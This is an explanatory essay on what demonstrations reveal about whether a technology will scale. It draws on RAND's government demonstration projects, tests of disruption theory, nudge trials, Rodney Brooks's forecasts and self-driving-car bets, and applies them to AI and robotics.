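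Suppose 10 of every 100 projects scale. Nine of those ten produce a good demonstration, but so do 36 of the 90 that never scale (40%). Only nine of the 45 projects with a good demonstration scale, so a good demonstration raises the chance of scaling from 10% to 20%. The lack of a good demonstration is more informative, because only one of the 55 projects without one scales (less than 2%).

Successful projects are better known than failed ones, so people overestimate how often a good demonstration leads to scaling. If they remember all nine successes but only six of the 36 projects that demonstrated well and then failed, they will think the rate is 60%.

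### Twenty-four government demonstrations

*Analysis of Federally Funded Demonstration Projects* (Baer, Johnson and Merrow, 1976) compares 24 projects in which the American government helped pay to demonstrate a technology for commercial use. A companion volume by Baer, Conover and colleagues (1976) describes the individual cases, which include nuclear reactors, synthetic fuels, factory-built housing, a personal rapid transit system and a hydraulic artificial knee.

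In the successful projects, the developers had usually mastered the technology before the demonstration began. The idea tended to come from outside the federal government, and local participants shared the cost and risk. A strong industry was ready to make and sell the product, the planners had involved everyone it was meant for, and there was no tight deadline. Large projects with heavy federal funding were especially likely to have difficulty. Baer and colleagues concluded that technologies spread because customers want them rather than because developers push them, and that demonstrations do little to overcome institutional barriers.

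With only 24 projects, some of these patterns may be due to chance, and they don't show what caused what. A city that expects a new transit system to fail will not want to put its own money into it, so cost sharing could predict success without contributing to it. An investor could use it as a predictor either way. But if a government forced cities to share the cost, cost sharing would no longer predict success, because cities would have to contribute even to projects they expected to fail.

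The conclusion about institutions applies most directly to AI. Malpractice insurers can refuse to cover a program even if it reads scans well in a demonstration. The finding about cost sharing fits warehouse robots, since Staples risked its own money on 30 of them and then bought more. It fits humanoid robots less well, because most of their funding comes from investors rather than customers.

### Christensen's theory and its 77 cases

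One well-known theory, disruptive innovation, does predict that products will climb from a small market to a larger one. Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, named the theory and based it mainly on the history of computer disk drives. In this theory, leading companies improve their products for their most profitable customers until the products do more than ordinary customers need. This "overshoot" leaves room for a newcomer with something simpler and cheaper. In *What Is Disruptive Innovation?*, Christensen, Raynor and McDonald (2015) explain that the newcomer then improves its product, moves upmarket, where profits are higher, and challenges the leaders.

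In *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review), Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested the theory on 77 examples from Christensen's first two books about it. They asked about 80 experts, most of them academics, whether each case had the theory's four elements.

| Element of the theory | Cases out of 77 |
|---|---:|
| Leading companies were steadily improving their products | 53 |
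| The improvements overshot what customers needed | 17 |
| The leaders could have responded but failed to | 47 |
| The leaders floundered as a result | 48 |
| **All four** | **7** |

The finding that only seven of 77 cases met all four conditions is weak evidence against disruption theory, because four conditions rarely occur together. If they occurred independently at the rates in the table, only four or five cases would meet all of them. Sixty cases lacked overshoot. Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) argues that overshoot is a side issue and that only the 53 cases in which the leaders were improving are a fair test. The totals imply that the leaders floundered in at least 24 of those 53 cases, and possibly in as many as 48.

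Baatartogtokh replied that the theory needs overshoot to explain why the leaders leave room for a newcomer, and pointed out that Christensen and his co-author had picked the 77 cases themselves, so the sample should have favoured the theory.

The cases where the leaders survived are the most useful for judging the market ladder. In some, the new product kept serving a different market. In 2003, for example, Christensen and Michael Raynor predicted that ultrasound would displace X-rays and other radiation imaging. Instead, X-ray tomography and then MRI improved so much that ultrasound remained in specialised uses such as prenatal care. Ultrasound saturated prematurely because the standard it had to meet kept rising. Just Walk Out had a similar problem in supermarkets once smart carts offered a cheaper way to skip the queue.

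A company can also reach the next market and earn too little there. King (2017), in *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, describes how Kodak, a film company, consulted Christensen about digital cameras and at one time held 28% of the North American market for them. Kodak still went bankrupt, because digital cameras earned thin margins and their owners did not have to keep buying film. In the investment model, Kodak reached the next market but *V*, the value of success, was too small.

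The 77 cases can't give a success rate for AI products, because the experts judged whether established companies floundered, not whether newcomers reached a larger market. But the cases do weaken the assumption that a cheap, limited product will naturally reach a larger market.

### Why published effects shrink

Governments use nudges, such as reworded reminder letters, to influence what people do without new rules or payments. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, collected 126 randomised trials of nudges covering 23 million people, including every trial by two of the largest government "nudge units" in the United States. They compared these with trials published in academic journals. The average nudge raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials, but by only 1.4 points in the government trials.

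Most of the apparent drop in nudges' effects when governments use them on large numbers of people was never real. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap between published trials and government use to selective publication, which small trials made worse, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges.

Suppose, for example, that a nudge truly raises take-up by 2 percentage points, but the trials are small enough to have a standard error of 4 points. If journals publish only statistically significant gains, a trial must show a gain of about 7.8 points to be published. About 7% of trials will reach that threshold by luck, and their estimates will all be at least 3.9 times the true effect.

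A robot company does much the same if it films 20 attempts and releases the best one. A robot that succeeds on a tenth of its attempts has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20. The video would be genuine, but viewers could learn little from it about how often the robot works.

The problem of selection also applies to AI. This is a reason to give more weight to tests such as the MASAI breast-screening trial, which set its criterion for success in advance and counted every woman it enrolled. The sixfold drop doesn't apply, because developers can improve a robot or a model after its trial, while a reminder letter stays the same. An AI product may therefore do better in its second market than in its first demonstration.

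### Rodney Brooks's dated forecasts

Brooks's record as a forecaster is easy to check because on 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most give a year before which something will not happen, and some also give a year by which it will. The table lists five of the predictions and their status in mid-2026, when Brooks reviewed those that remained.

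| Prediction in 2018 | Dates | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Far short of 50 |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | Not before 2027 | Below 8.5% in 2025 |
| A major city bans human drivers from a sizeable area | 2027 to 2031 | No city close to doing so |
| Suborbital tourist flights more than once a week | 2022 to 2026 | Both companies had paused flights |
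| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Brooks credits large language models |

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that his predictions had held up pretty well but had been a little too optimistic overall. By the middle of the year, he had settled every prediction dated before 2030, seven of them ahead of time, and 19 remained open.

This is good evidence that Brooks resists hype, but weaker evidence that he can tell when a technology will scale. A prediction that something won't happen before 2028 is correct if it happens in 2029, in 2100 or never, so a pessimist will score well whenever most projects run late. Brooks also gives no probabilities, so nobody can check whether the things he considers 80% likely happen 80% of the time.

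Some of his scores depend on definitions. He counts large language models as the big idea that came after deep learning, but they are deep neural networks, and Brooks's *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* presents them as the latest result of the same line of research.

Brooks has also added a category called "hemming and hawing", for achievements that look like something he said would take much longer but fall short of the original promise. His main example is Waymo, because people still help its cars remotely. In 2018 he predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in a restricted area. Many Waymo passengers would say they have already used one. It is fair for Brooks to hold companies to their promises, but he waived the objection about remote help for his 50-city prediction,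 where he expected to be right anyway.

Brooks admits he missed the growth of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which had launched 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026. He calculates this as growth of 38% a year. A complex machine can therefore scale quickly, even if most do not.

Brooks blames many bad forecasts on confusion between four time scales. New research ideas take 10 to 20 years to produce a solid laboratory demonstration, and some take much longer. Hype about them can build in about a year. Software typically needs 20 years or more to reach mass use, and hardware needs longer. A technology reshapes the economy only after more than 50 years of large-scale use. He first heard a talk about a self-driving car on a motorway near Munich in 1987, 20 years before the Urban Challenge made the idea seem practical.

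When a reader asked whether these periods were getting shorter, Brooks replied that people always make the mistake of thinking their own time is different. That is a fair warning, but adoption could have sped up even if people have wrongly said so before. The quick spread of generative AI among individuals suggests that it may have, though using a chatbot is much easier than rebuilding a business around one. Brooks chose his own examples, most of them famous, so his time scales are better treated as an engineer's experience than as measurements.

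### Self-driving cars as a guide to all AI

Sceptics can be as overconfident as enthusiasts. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, recall a 1920 New York Times editorial that claimed spaceflight was impossible because a rocket would have nothing to push against. Bar-Hillel was similarly wrong about machine translation. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wanted to avoid both kinds of mistake, yet they put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 at only 0.4%.

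They define transformative AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do nearly all valuable work for about the cost of human labour, which they set at $25 an hour, or less. They name ten conditions for it, including better algorithms, cheap robots and no war that derails progress. They then estimate the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones have been met, and multiply the ten probabilities.

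Self-driving cars are one of their main reasons for doubting the software. They call driving "child's play" compared with general intelligence, since even baby animals can cross unfamiliar ground without hitting things. Yet years of heavy investment had not made self-driving cars reliable. They blame the many rare situations a car can meet and how slow and expensive it is to practice driving. AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, played 44 million games in nine hours, whereas companies need years and billions of dollars to collect driving experience.

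They also list 31 forecasts of when self-driving cars would arrive, dating from 1940 to 2023. They grade 27 as too optimistic and the other four as undecided. However, eight of the 31 came from Tesla's chief executive, and none came from people who expected a long wait. The list is good evidence that enthusiasts were wrong, but it doesn't show that most informed people shared their view.

In *Self driving car bets* (2023), the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes betting about a dozen times, mostly at even odds, that self-driving ride services would be available in ten American cities by July 2023. Almost everyone he talked to in 2016 thought a 50% chance was too high, and three people who worked on the cars thought it was crazy. Christiano lost the bets, and then guessed that it would take another two and a half years before the public could hail a driverless car in ten of the country's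 50 largest cities.

Almost three years later he reported that Waymo listed 11 such cities, though he thought a few might still have waiting lists. He judged that deployment had been faster than most technical people expected in 2016. By 2026, then, most of the pessimists looked wrong about the technology, as an optimist had in 2023. Investors also raised their valuation of Waymo, from the $30 billion that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had cited as a sign of trouble to $126 billion by 2026.

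Christiano also questions whether driving tells us much about other work. He accepts that the gap between "pretty good" and good enough is larger than benchmark scores suggest, but he says driving may be a hard problem because evolution has made people excellent at seeing and reacting quickly. Driving also depends unusually heavily on never lapsing, because a driver makes a long series of quick decisions with no chance to check them, whereas a programmer can write tests and think again. One reader of *Self driving car bets* added that a car's computer has to be cheap and use little power, while developers can improve language models by making them much larger.

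These are good objections for programming, where agents have since done well. They are weaker for work such as making payments or reading scans without a doctor, where a single error can outweigh the savings from many correct answers. Driving is a useful guide to jobs in which practice is expensive and rare mistakes do serious harm.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also discuss slow progress in walking robots, simulations of a worm's nervous system, and radiology. But they acknowledge that AI had advanced surprisingly fast at playing Go, predicting protein structures, and handling text. Someone who used those as reference cases would have expected fast progress almost everywhere.

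Multiplying ten probabilities also contributes a lot to the low figure of 0.4%. Ten steps with a 58% chance each give about 0.4%, while ten with an 80% chance give 11%, so moderate disagreement about each step changes the result greatly. Success at one step can also make another easier, as when more efficient software needs fewer chips. The method allows for this in principle, because each estimate assumes success at the earlier steps, but making that adjustment fully ten times in a row is hard.

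### Which signs have evidence behind them

Anyone judging a demonstration should ask how many attempts the developers made and whether they set the standard for success in advance. The nudge trials support this, since selection explained most of the difference between the published and government results. Figure's count of its robot's successes and failures in rented homes is therefore much more useful than a flawless video.

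The RAND projects give weaker support for considering who is taking the risk. A customer who pays for a trial and then pays for more is a better sign than an investor who hopes customers will appear. It also helps to know whether the regulators, insurers or managers who could block the product took part in the trial, because technical success alone is unlikely to persuade them.

Other signs are plausible but are supported only by argument or a few cases. Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to determine whether driverless taxis are profitable. Waymo's remote help looks cheap, so a falling intervention rate might be better evidence of reliability than of profit. Agents learned programming much faster than cars learned to drive, probably in part because programming is easier to practice and check, but that comparison can't show how much ease of practice or checking matters in other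 jobs. How fast rival products improve may matter too, since a product can get better every year, as medical ultrasound might have done, and still fall further behind the alternatives.
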